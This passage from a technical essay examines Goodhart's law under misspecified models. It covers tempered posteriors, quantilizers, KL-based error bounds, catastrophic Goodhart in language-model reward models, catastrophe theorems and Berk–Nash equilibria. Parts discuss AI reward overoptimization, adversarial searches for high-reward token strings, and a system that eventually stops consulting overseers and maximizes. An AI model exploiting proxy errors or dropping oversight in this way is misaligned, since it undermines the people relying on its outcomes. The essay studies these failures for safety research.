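The slope shrinks but stays positive for every η above zero, so the choice never changes. At η = 0 the slope is zero and all treatments tie.

A lower prediction could help if the analyst can reject the winning option. An analyst who sets η to 0.001 would choose a safe alternative worth 0.5 and avoid the loss. But this η makes 100 observations count as a tenth of one, so the analyst would also reject a treatment that worked. With a million observations, the same η would bring the slope back to 0.95.

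The wider posterior does not help a cautious chooser either. If the slope has posterior mean m and standard deviation s, the predicted outcome at t has mean mt and standard deviation st. A chooser who subtracts c standard deviations from the mean ranks the treatments by (m − cs)t. That chooser picks t = 1 if m is greater than cs and t = 0 if m is smaller, and so never picks 0.9.

Tempering can have only a limited effect on a choice. *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification* (2026) tempers the likelihood when deciding which of several models fits a moving object. If the models have equal prior probabilities, this changes the confidence in each model but not which one is most probable. If the priors are unequal, tempering can change which model is chosen. For example, if the prior favors model A by nine to one and the data favor model B by twenty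 to one, ordinary Bayes picks B. With η = 0.5, the data favor B by only about 4.5 to one, so A is chosen.

A more direct way to guard a decision against a wrong belief is to test it under the worst belief nearby. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, evaluate each action under the least favorable distribution within a fixed KL divergence of the posterior, which they find by tilting the posterior towards parameters for which the action does badly. *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) objects that a large dataset concentrates the posterior so much that all the nearby beliefs are nearly the same, even if the model is badly wrong. On the peaked line with 10,000 observations, a limit of one nat allows the mean slope to fall by only about 0.004, so the decision would look robust even though it is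 worthless.

Tempering has more influence on an optimizer designed to try uncertain options. Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, study a method that fits a model to the options tried so far and uses both its predictions and its uncertainty to decide what to try next. A smaller η keeps the model uncertain about neglected options, so the optimizer is more likely to test them. They say their main target is misplaced confidence rather than a wrong class of models. The benefit comes from new observations, which the analyst with the peaked line does not collect before choosing.

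Softening the choice leaves the line as it is. The analyst draws t at random from the uniform distribution weighted by exp(kt), where k is β times the slope. The average true outcome is

M(k) = ∫₀¹ V(t)·e^(kt) dt / ∫₀¹ e^(kt) dt.

The denominator is (e^k − 1)/k. The numerator has one part for each side of the peak:

∫₀^0.9 (t/0.9)·e^(kt) dt = e^(0.9k)/k − (e^(0.9k) − 1)/(0.9k²),

∫_0.9^1 10(1 − t)·e^(kt) dt = 10(e^k − e^(0.9k))/k² − e^(0.9k)/k.

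The terms in e^(0.9k)/k cancel, which gives

M(k) = [10(e^k − e^(0.9k)) − (e^(0.9k) − 1)/0.9] / [k(e^k − 1)].

For k = 5, this is 485.1/737.1, or about 0.66. At k = 0, every treatment is equally likely and the average is 0.50.

| k | Average score | Average true outcome | Share of choices above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 21% |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 63% |
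| 20 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 86% |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 99% |

A random draw that moderately favors high scores does better than either a purely random choice or the maximum, because many treatments with fairly high scores are good and the draw keeps the analyst from always picking the treatment with the worst error. But even the best such draw achieves well below the value of 1 available at t = 0.9, and a strong enough preference for high scores brings back nearly all the harm of choosing the maximum.

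The best k can't be found from the scores alone, because the average score keeps rising with k. The best k also depends on the error: it is about 5 when the peak is at 0.9 and about 15 when the peak is at 0.99, although the fitted slope is almost the same in both cases (0.95 and 0.995). *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) handles this problem by choosing the weights on the reference model and the reward model using a small set of prompts with checkable answers. This resembles choosing η from data, except that the data must include the true value of the candidate outputs.

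In an example with two possible answers, Wang and colleagues also note that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes how often a random draw picks each answer, but not which answer scores highest, so a hard choice stays the same. On the peaked line, tempering changes a soft choice in the same way. Halving the slope halves k, which has the same effect as halving β. An analyst who wants a softer choice can therefore lower β and leave the estimate unchanged.

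### When should a Bayesian act on the pseudo-true value?

In large samples, tempering with a fixed η usually still leads to the pseudo-true parameter and, as McLatchie and colleagues showed, to nearly the same predictions as without tempering. One could still defend acting on the best-fitting model when nothing better is available, and Andrews and colleagues examine when a Bayesian would agree. They assume that the researcher knows the data distribution exactly, so there is no sampling error. The model implies a set of equations, and under misspecification the two sides of some equations differ at the true parameter. The researcher has one prior for the parameter and another for these differences.

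A simple case is a restaurant listed on five ratings sites, each with unlimited reviews. Its long-run averages are 3.8, 4.0, 4.2, 4.4 and 4.6, and the model assumes that all five equal the true value θ. Let Q(θ) be the sum of the squared differences between θ and the five averages. Q is smallest at the pseudo-true value, 4.2, where it equals 0.4. If the researcher believes that the gaps are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance c, then

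posterior for θ ∝ prior for θ · exp(−Q(θ)/2c).

This has the form of a tempered posterior with a learning rate of 1/c, so a low learning rate corresponds to a belief that the gaps are large. But Q doesn't grow with the number of reviews, so the posterior stays uncertain even with unlimited data.

As c approaches zero, the posterior concentrates on 4.2. Andrews and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the loss, the best decision then approaches the one that treats the pseudo-true value as correct. This requires the researcher to believe beforehand that the sites are almost unbiased, and to still believe that their biases are as small as possible after seeing them disagree by up to 0.8 stars.

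Small changes to the prior undo this result. Suppose the researcher is 99% sure that the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.05, and leaves a 1% chance that it is 0.3. With a flat prior on θ, the observed disagreement is so improbable under the smaller value that the probability of that value falls from 99% to less than one in 10²⁸. Andrews and colleagues prove that this happens generally when the data are inconsistent with the model. As the main prior assumes ever smaller gaps, any fixed alternative that allows all possible gaps ends up with nearly all the posterior weight, however little it had at first. Concentration also fails if the prior for the gaps has heavy tails, even if their typical size approaches zero.

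If the researcher simply caps the size of the misspecification, more disagreement between the sites oddly makes the answer look more precise. Assuming that the squared gaps add up to at most 0.5 means that θ must be within 0.14 of 4.2. If all five sites had shown exactly 4.2, the same cap would have allowed values up to 0.32 away.

Andrews and colleagues instead offer an interval that widens with the disagreement. For the five sites, the 95% interval is 4.2 ± 0.39. Its average coverage is correct for every prior in a broad class, however large the gaps are. These priors assume that the gaps average zero, so the interval can't correct for a bias towards harbour views that all the sites share. Such a bias would raise all five averages without increasing the disagreement between them.

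Their analysis concerns a decision by someone who already has a fixed quantity in mind. A search adds another problem, because a diner who ranks a thousand restaurants by their pseudo-true values relies on the same assumption for each one, and tends to end up at a restaurant that looks better than it is because the assumption fails there.

### Does Bayes beat Goodhart?

A Bayesian can reply that the belief is at fault in all these examples, and that maximizing is fine. Someone who suspected a drop near t = 1 would not have picked t = 1. *AISC team report*, from the 2023 AI Safety Camp, a programme for short research projects, sets out this reply, which amounts to Smith and Winkler's remedy of choosing the option with the highest posterior mean. If the chooser's belief about the proxy's errors is ideal, no softer rule can do better on average with the same knowledge.

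Such a chooser won't always prefer the highest score. Suppose true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors in the scores are also normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for nine-tenths of the scores and 5 for the rest, but the chooser can't tell which are which. An option with a score of 2 is probably one of the reliable ones, and its expected true value is 1.45. A score of 6 almost certainly comes from a large error, and that option's expected true value is only 0.23, so the correct Bayesian choice is the option that scored 2.

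In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski accepts that maximizing is right if the belief is right, but doubts that anyone can supply such a belief. Stuart Armstrong had proposed that an AI system should represent its uncertainty about human values and maximize expected value. Demski replies that guarantees for Bayesian methods often require one of the hypotheses to be true, an assumption known as *realizability*, but the world is far more complicated than any explicit list of hypotheses.

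In the peaked-line example, an analyst who considers only straight lines can never learn about the peak. Suppose the analyst had also given the true curve a prior probability of one in a million. With the same 100 observations and noise variance, the data favor that curve over the best line by 50 nats. That easily overcomes the prior, so the analyst would pick t = 0.9, the best possible choice. Tempering with η = 0.2 reduces the advantage to 10 nats, or about 22,000 to one. The analyst would still be about 98% sure of the line and would pick t = 1, which is worthless, because tempering weakens the evidence of the model's error.

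Tempering could also help if the data had wrongly reduced the weight of a good hypothesis. But it only moves weight among the hypotheses on the list. If the truth has a prior probability of zero, its posterior probability is also zero for every η.

Demski puts more trust in *calibration*, which means that estimates of a given size turn out right on average. If options with an expected value above 0.99 usually turn out to be worth 0.5, a calibrated learner lowers its estimates for them. Calibration does much to solve regressional Goodhart, but Bayesian learning doesn't guarantee calibration when the model is wrong. Calibration can't solve extremal Goodhart, because the learner has seen too few extreme cases to check its estimates there.

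A chooser can pick a worthless option even when the true measure of value is on its list of candidates. Suppose the true measure has a weight of 0.4, and several wrong ones that agree with one another have a combined weight of 0.6. Option A scores 0 on the true measure and 1 on the others, so its expected value is 0.6. Option B scores 0.55 on every measure, so its expected value is 0.55. The chooser takes A, which is worthless on the true measure. Demski concludes that, in the worst case, the true measure needs a weight above one-half to be sure of any influence. Multiplying the scores together, with the weights as exponents, would give A a total of zero and favor B. Demski mentions this alternative but expects it to have its own problems.

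In a comment, Armstrong agrees that realizability is necessary. Armstrong's approach defines human values as the result of a specified procedure, so the correct answer is on the list by construction if the list is large enough. Armstrong also argues that the worst case is unlikely if true value falls steeply when something important is lost. The expected value would then fall steeply too, and the chooser would avoid such options. In the example above, A would lose if its score on the true measure were −1 instead of 0. Demski agrees that such information can reduce the problem but is unsure whether it can solve the problem.

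Another commenter proposes that the system ask its overseers whenever plausible hypotheses disagree about a plan. Familiar plans would then have an advantage, because the hypotheses mostly agree about them. Demski doubts that this advantage survives a strong search. The hypotheses were all fitted to feedback about familiar plans, so they differ more about unfamiliar ones, and there are many more unfamiliar plans to search. Some of these may get extremely high scores from most hypotheses and terrible ones from the rest. Asking also uses resources, so the system will eventually stop asking and maximize over the remaining uncertainty.

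The AI Safety Camp team points out that when the belief is only an estimate, the chooser maximizes an estimated expectation. This is itself a proxy for the ideal expectation, so the original problem of optimizing a proxy recurs. In the example with unreliable scores, suppose the chooser believes that one score in a thousand has the large error, when it is really one in ten. The table compares this chooser with one who has the correct belief and one who thinks every score is reliable.

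| Score | Expected true value, correct belief | Expected by a chooser who believes 1 in 1,000 is unreliable | Expected by a chooser who believes all are reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | **1.45** | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 2.38 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 0.41 | **2.93** | 3.20 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.15 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.25 | **4.80** |

If there is one option at each score, the chooser with the wrong estimate takes the option with a score of 4, expects 2.93 and gets 0.41 on average. This chooser allows for unreliable scores and avoids the two highest ones, but still picks the score at which the estimated belief is most misleading.

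The team suspects that adding a further distribution to represent doubt about the estimated belief would not help, because anything the chooser knew that improved the estimate should already have been in the belief. The team hopes that Bayesian reasoning still narrows the gap, and in this example it does so slightly. A chooser who trusts every score takes the option with a score of 6 and gets 0.23. Modelling the errors badly gains 0.18 over that, while modelling them correctly would have gained 1.22.

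## Can a limit on optimization bound the selected error, even in the tails?

On the peaked line, a random draw that moderately favored high scores did better than taking the maximum, but there was no way to tell from the scores how strong that preference should be. A more general bound on the damage applies to any search and depends only on the strength of the search and the distribution of the proxy's errors.

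Let p be the distribution of the options that a search picks, and K its KL divergence from the reference distribution. Write E_p and E_ref for averages under the two distributions. The identity behind soft optimization holds for any function of the options, so the error e can replace U, and any positive number λ can replace β. Dropping the last divergence in it, which is never negative, leaves

λ·E_p[e] − K ≤ ln E_ref[exp(λe)].

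Let ē be the average error under the reference distribution. The errors have *sub-Gaussian* tails of scale σ if, for every λ,

E_ref[exp(λ(e − ē))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2).

Normal errors with standard deviation σ meet this condition with equality. Combining the two inequalities gives

E_p[e] ≤ ē + K/λ + λσ²/2.

The right side is smallest at λ = √(2K)/σ, where it becomes

E_p[e] ≤ ē + σ√(2K).

Mroueh proves this inequality for the rewards of a language model, where it limits the reward any training algorithm can reach at a given K. The inequality holds for any fixed function of the options, so it also holds for the error.

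The error at each option can be fixed, because the only randomness is in which option the search draws. Suppose harbour views and similar biases give restaurant ratings in a large town permanent errors, normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of half a star. Any selection method whose KL divergence from a random pick is at most 2 nats then has an average error of at most 0.5·√4, or one star.

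The limit can be close to the actual average error. If the scores consist only of normally distributed error, best-of-1,000 has a K of 5.91, which limits its average error to 3.44σ. The actual average is 3.24σ.

Since V = U − e, the same inequality guarantees a minimum true value:

E_p[V] ≥ E_p[U] − ē − σ√(2K).

If the scores are normal with standard deviation s, soft optimization raises their average by s√(2K). The guaranteed true value therefore rises with K whenever σ is smaller than s, no matter how the errors depend on the true values.

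### The link to PAC-Bayes bounds

The same inequality is the core of *PAC-Bayes bounds*, which learning theorists use to limit the loss of a randomly drawn model on new data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Here the options are parameters θ and the reference distribution is the prior π. The error is the gap between a parameter's expected loss on new data, L(θ), and its average loss on the n data points in the sample, L̂(θ). Suppose the loss on a single data point has sub-Gaussian tails of scale s, and the analyst fixes λ in advance. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior ρ satisfies

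E_ρ[L] ≤ E_ρ[L̂] + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/λ + λs²/(2n).

The posterior proportional to π(θ)·exp(−λL̂(θ)) minimizes the right side, for the same reason that p_β was the best soft choice. If L̂ is the average log loss, this is the tempered posterior with η = λ/n.

Tempering therefore makes the posterior less likely to concentrate on parameters that fit the sample well by luck. But the randomness in this bound comes from the sample, and L is an average over the distribution that produced the data, so the bound doesn't limit the error at the option someone later picks with the fitted model. To limit that error, the analyst would have to apply the inequality again to the options, with a σ that covers the model's fixed errors.

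### Heavy tails

The limit σ√(2K) holds only if large errors are rare enough. Mroueh also proves a version for sub-gamma tails, which can fall off as slowly as an exponential. This version adds a term cK, where c is the scale of the tail, so in a strong search, where K is large, the limit grows roughly in proportion to K.

If the error has still heavier tails, a limit on KL divergence does not bound its mean, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than every exponential. For any such distribution with a finite mean, there is another with an arbitrarily high mean whose KL divergence from the first is arbitrarily close to zero.

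To construct it, they raise the probability of exceeding a large t to c/t for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the mean, and the cost is roughly

(c/t) · ln(1/P),

where P is the original probability of exceeding t. For normal errors, ln(1/P) grows like t², so the cost rises with t. For heavy tails, ln(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls to zero.

Suppose errors exceed t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, so their mean is 1.5. Raising the probability of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred increases the mean to 16.5, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. Raising the probability of an error above a million to one in 100,000 gives the same mean with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

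Kwa and colleagues extend this to language models trained with a KL penalty. If the true value is light-tailed but errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous proxy reward, almost no divergence from the original model and no more true value than that model. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, although such a policy is no worse than the original model. They prove that such policies exist, but whether training finds one depends on the training dynamics. They think the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together if the penalty weight is fixed, and are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a set level.

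Their positive theorems require the error to be independent of the true value. If the error and the true value are both light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. A similar pair of theorems covers accepting any option that scores above a threshold t. As t rises, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit if the error is light-tailed, but returns to the average over all options if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value.

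A counterexample shows how much depends on independence. Let V be standard normal, and let the error be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. If the two are independent, an option with score U is worth U/5 on average, so higher scores are always better. Now remove the error from every option whose true value is below −1 or above 1. The proxy is more accurate than before and still unbiased at every true value. Yet the average true value of options scoring above t no longer grows without limit. It tends to 1 as t rises, because nearly all of the very high scores come from options with a large error, and an option worth close to 1 needs less error to reach a given score than one worth 0. (Kwa and colleagues, who devised the example, give the limit as 0.)

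Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study other forms of dependence. If the true value and the error are jointly normal with mean zero, variances a and b, and covariance c, then the average true value of options scoring above a high threshold m is about

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

This grows with m whenever the true value has the larger variance. If the error has the larger variance, a strong negative covariance can make it decrease with m instead. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the true value falls on average by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score, even though both tails are light. The error stays within its limit but grows faster than the score.

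Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large where the true value is small. Selecting for high scores then drives the true value to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had concluded that the tail of the error decides whether over-optimization is merely useless or harmful. But in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, a lighter tail makes the true value fall faster, so knowing how heavy the tail is isn't enough to tell whether over-optimization will be useless or harmful.

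Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They could measure only the distribution of the reward, because nobody had the true values needed to calculate the error. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, Starling's rewards looked roughly normally distributed. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's rewards also looked normally distributed, while Starling's were ambiguous.

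They then used an optimization method to search for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the original language model would almost never produce it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model, and its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher.

Kwa and colleagues take this as evidence of light-tailed errors. But samples of this size would probably miss an error that affects one text in a million, and the optimization covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Kwa and colleagues also observe that overoptimization would not occur if the errors were both light-tailed and independent. Other researchers have measured overoptimization in reward models, so they suspect that the independence assumption fails.

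Capping the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart in their sense, but it can introduce new errors. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would treat a large loss and a ruinous one the same. Capping the score also doesn't limit the error, because the true value of a high-scoring option can still be extremely low.

### Quantilizers

Another way to limit a search requires no assumption about the tails. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from an AI safety research institute, introduced Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*. A quantilizer ranks the options by proxy score and draws one at random from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution, such as the top 1%. (This q is a number between 0 and 1, unlike the distribution q(x) used earlier.)

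Let c(x) be any cost that is never negative, such as the size of the proxy's error. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of each option in the top fraction by 1/q and reduces the probability of all the others to zero. The expected cost is therefore

(1/q) · E_ref[c, counted only in the top fraction] ≤ (1/q) · E_ref[c].

The bound doesn't require knowing which options are harmful. It holds even if all the harmful options are in the top fraction, in which case it is exact. Best-of-n has a similar bound, because it multiplies the probability of any option by at most n.

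*When to use quantilization* explains that quantilizing gives the best guaranteed value if the part of true value missing from the proxy can only be a cost. An opponent free to place costs anywhere, with their average fixed, would put them where the search had raised the probability most. The best defense is to cap that increase at a factor of 1/q and apply the full increase to the highest-scoring options. The post argues that people may forget some failures when they write down a reward, but are unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This makes human behavior a plausible base distribution.

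*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related result for an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If high rewards are common enough and at most 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the average regret is at most about 0.06. To set the threshold, the agent must know the limit on the share of corrupt states.

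*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate the expected error. It also warns that lowering q seems to improve performance until the quantilizer fails, possibly suddenly. A quantilizer may also build a successor that maximizes.

Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. If a quantilizer makes ten decisions, each from the top tenth, it can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by ten billion. This matters only if the harm depends on the combination of decisions, rather than being the sum of the harm from each one.

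### One option in a million

Suppose the scores are standard normal and the proxy is exact except for the highest-scoring millionth of the options, those above about 4.75. It overrates each of these by 100. The average error is 0.0001, and an analyst who measures the true values of 10,000 randomly chosen options will find no error 99% of the time.

Best-of-n picks an overrated option whenever it draws at least one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

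| Options compared (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of an overrated winner | Average error | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 3.14 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 1.0% | 1.0 | 2.86 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 9.5% | 9.5 | −5.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 63% | 63 | −58 |

Increasing the search from a thousand options to a million raises the average error from nearly zero to 63, although the KL divergence only slightly more than doubles. The errors are bounded, so their tails are sub-Gaussian, but the smallest valid σ is about 19, while their standard deviation is only 0.1. Using the standard deviation as σ in the formula would give a limit of 0.5 for the larger search, far below the actual average error.

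The standard deviation does give a valid limit with a different measure of search power. The *chi-squared divergence* χ² is the average, under the reference distribution, of the squared difference between 1 and the factor by which the search changes each option's probability. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

E_p[e] ≤ ē + (standard deviation of e)·√χ².

For best-of-n, Mroueh shows that χ² is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). This bound grows roughly in proportion to n, while the KL divergence grows only logarithmically. The next table compares the limits.

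| | Best-of-1,000 | Best-of-1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual average error | 0.10 | 63 |
| Limit from KL divergence, σ = 19 | 65 | 96 |
| Limit from chi-squared divergence, standard deviation 0.1 | 2.2 | 71 |
| Limit from the factor n, average error 0.0001 | 0.10 | 100 |

All three limits hold, but each depends on the errors' σ, standard deviation or average, which the rare errors determine. An analyst who saw none of these rare errors in 10,000 draws would estimate all three quantities as zero and conclude that any search is safe.

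If an analyst checks m random draws and finds no large error, they can be 95% confident that such errors make up less than about 3/m of the reference distribution. The probability that a best-of-n search picks one could still be as high as about 3n/m. Keeping that below 1% takes about 300n checked options. For a single search, an analyst who knew the true values of that many options could take the best of them and ignore the proxy. The check is therefore worthwhile only if the same proxy will be used for many searches.

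Even if the analyst knows that the unseen errors are rare, bounding their average also requires a limit on how large they can be. That limit has to come from outside the sample, perhaps from physics or from a cap on how much harm any option can do.

Data from the search itself would be far more informative than data from the reference distribution. Measuring the option selected by a single best-of-1,000,000 search would reveal the problem 63% of the time, but this requires taking that option or testing it safely.

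### Setting the limit from a generalization bound

In January 2023, Jeremy Gillen proposed using a *generalization bound* to choose q from data, so that the reliability of the proxy determines how hard a system optimizes. A generalization bound is an upper limit on a model's average loss on new data from the same distribution, and a developer can obtain one from a validation set.

The system has a probability distribution over the true value of each possible policy. The generalization bound limits this distribution's average log loss over ordinary policies. If a constant is added to keep the loss from being negative, the quantilizer argument shows that the average loss on the chosen policies can be at most 1/q times as large. The system considers every assignment of true values that satisfies this limit and picks the distribution over policies with the best worst case. The result is often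 a quantilizer, though it sometimes also excludes the very highest-ranked policies, because their estimates are too noisy.

Taylor had proved a simpler version. If the proxy is off by at most k on average under the base distribution, the average true value is at least

(average score in the top fraction q) − k/q.

A smaller q raises both the first term and the penalty, so there is a best q. In the one-in-a-million example, k is 0.0001 and the best q is about one in 2,600. The average score is then 3.62, and the average true value is 3.36, exactly the value the formula guarantees. So the method works well when k is correct.

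After 10,000 clean draws, an analyst who sets k to zero will lower q without limit and end up among the overrated options. An analyst who knows that no error exceeds 100 can be 95% confident that k is below 0.03. The best q is then about 6.8%, with a guaranteed true value of 1.49. Without a known limit on the error, a clean sample does not justify any finite k.

Theoretical guarantees tend to be loose too. Gillen cites a bound of about 16% on the error of a handwritten-digit classifier whose actual error was about 1.8%. Staying within a loose bound is safe but limits performance, so developers have a reason to optimize a little harder than the bound allows. They would probably see no harm from each small increase until one went too far.

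Another objection is that nearly every way of softening a choice is the best response to some worst case. A KL penalty, for instance, is optimal against a certain set of possible errors in the reward. Proving that quantilizing is optimal in this sense therefore doesn't show that it is the right method without a further argument that the errors it assumes resemble the real ones.

Quantilizing also fails if the only way to score well is to do harm, because every option in the top fraction is then harmful and randomizing among them doesn't help. The formula still holds, but the average cost under the base distribution is too high for it to guarantee anything.

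Gillen suggests using a distribution of human-like policies as the base, since people can evaluate the outcomes of such policies. Useful plans would be so rare in a uniform distribution over all possible plans that finding them would require a much stronger search, which would in turn need a much better proxy.

### How general are the catastrophe theorems?

Two 2026 papers prove that maximizing an imperfect proxy can lead to disaster, under different assumptions about how the proxy arises. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a proxy must contain about the true reward to be safe. They consider an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes.

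Marklund and colleagues compare two baselines. In the first, a system acts without any information about its environment or the true reward, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies still. In the second, a highly capable system maximizes a reward unrelated to the true one, and may rearrange the world to do so. The second baseline can be far worse than the first. They call performance catastrophic if it is below a threshold V† between the two.

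Their main theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that they are also independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about. To reach V†, the proxy must then contain at least

(1/a) · KL(V†‖v)

bits of information about the true reward. Here a is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, and v is the value of the second baseline plus half its standard deviation. The divergence compares two coin flips that succeed with probabilities V† and v.

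A simplified case explains the factor 1/a. Suppose each outcome has one of a million labels, and the agent can reach only outcomes with one particular label, which the designer cannot predict. The agent takes the outcome with that label that scores highest on the proxy. The proxy is safe only if the highest-scoring outcome for every label is good, so the designer must supply information about a million separate rankings.

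The minimum number of bits depends heavily on values that nobody has measured. With V† = 0.5, v = 0.001 and a = 10⁻⁹, it is about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Many training datasets are larger than that. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive amounts by supposing that a single safe outcome could take terabytes to specify and that the designer would need millions or billions of such outcomes.

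The independence assumption is more restrictive. Under it, learning the value of one outcome provides no information about any other, whereas reward models are useful because they generalize. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second theorem for outcomes grouped into known cells, with the same reward throughout each cell and independent rewards across cells. The factor then depends on the probability that the agent can reach each cell. They argue that this probability can be as low as for a single outcome, but their argument assumes that the agent can reach either every outcome in a cell or none of them. If a capable agent can usually reach at least one outcome in a large cell, the factor is close to 1 and the required information can be small.

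A third theorem supports limiting the search. For any positive amount of information, there is a proxy and a level of KL-limited optimization that together do better than the first baseline, provided that some of the best uninformed policies are truly better than others. The theorem doesn't show how to find that level, and it concerns a well-chosen proxy rather than whichever one a developer has.

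In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) assume that the proxy has passed a test. They call a proxy catastrophic if every optimizer that pursues it strongly enough drives the true value to its minimum. If the test limits the share of states where the proxy is wrong, a catastrophic proxy can pass unless the test allows no errors at all. This result assumes a finite number of states, with true values that are all below a perfect score of 1 and not all equal. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches that can be set in four ways, one of which causes a crash. A proxy that gives the crash a perfect score but is correct about the other three settings is wrong about only a quarter of the states.

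In the continuous version, a state is a point in a box with any number of dimensions, and value functions are continuous and range from 0 to 1. A proxy passes if the probability that it differs from the true value by more than α is below β. However small α and β are, some catastrophic proxy passes. The proof constructs one by adding a narrow spike to the true value function at its worst point, much like the overrated millionth above.

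This theorem applies to far more value functions than Marklund and colleagues' result, because it doesn't assume that the values of different states are independent. But it shows only that a bad proxy exists. Cross and colleagues say the spike is not natural, and they expect most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict. They add that estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training produces.

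In their third model, the proxy increases with every attribute that people care about but may trade the attributes off differently than people would. For example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction might sacrifice all satisfaction to serve more meals. Such a proxy can lead to an outcome of a given badness exactly when an outcome that bad lies on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes where no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. This failure seems more plausible than a spike, though its severity depends on how bad the outcomes on the frontier get. An error in the trade-off can also affect many ordinary options, so a test on reference data is more likely to find it.

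The spike theorem describes what happens as optimization becomes unlimited. For a quantilizer whose base distribution is the one used in the test, the same test guarantees that the average true value is at most α + β/q below the average score. With α = 0.01, β = one in a million and q = one in a thousand, the shortfall is at most 0.011, even if the proxy has a spike at the worst possible state. Verifying that β by random testing, however, would take about three million draws with no large errors.

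## What changes when the choices generate the next data?

Best-of-n and quantilizers use a proxy fitted in advance. A chooser who acts repeatedly can refit the model after every outcome, but then the choices determine which data the model is fitted to. If the model is misspecified, its pseudo-true parameter is the best fit to a particular distribution of data. Choices that change this distribution can change the best fit, and the new fit can lead to different choices.

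Suppose a diner visits one of two restaurants every week and scores each meal relative to an average one. The diner considers two models of the scores. Model 1 predicts an average score of 1 at restaurant 1 and −1 at restaurant 2, and model 2 predicts the reverse. Both models are wrong, because the true averages are 0.6 at restaurant 1 and 0.2 at restaurant 2. Scores at each restaurant are normally distributed with variance 1, which both models get right. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared difference between their averages.

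| | True average | Divergence from model 1 | Divergence from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant 1 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| Restaurant 2 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

A meal at restaurant 1 favors model 1 by 1.2 nats on average, and a meal at restaurant 2 favors model 2 by 0.4. The pseudo-true model, the one that fits the combined data better, therefore depends on how often the diner visits each restaurant. If the fraction of visits to restaurant 1 is a, model 1 fits better when 1.2a > 0.4(1 − a), or a > 1/4, and model 2 fits better when a < 1/4.

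### Berk–Nash equilibrium

In 2016, the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced the *Berk–Nash equilibrium* for this situation. It pairs an action with a belief. The action is the best one given the belief, and the belief gives probability only to the models closest, in KL divergence, to the data that the action produces. "Berk" refers to Robert Berk, who had studied where the posterior of a wrong model settles when the data come from a fixed source.

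The diner has two such equilibria. Someone who always eats at restaurant 1 gets data that fit model 1 better, and restaurant 1 is the best choice under model 1. The same holds for restaurant 2 and model 2. A diner who always eats at restaurant 2 loses 0.4 on every visit. More meals there only make this diner more certain of model 2, which is badly wrong about restaurant 1, where the diner never eats.

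### Thompson sampling with two wrong models

The definition doesn't determine whether a learner reaches an equilibrium, or which one. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) answers both questions for *Thompson sampling*, a common method for bandit problems. In each round, the learner draws one model at random according to its posterior probability, takes the option with the highest expected reward under that model, and updates the posterior on the outcome.

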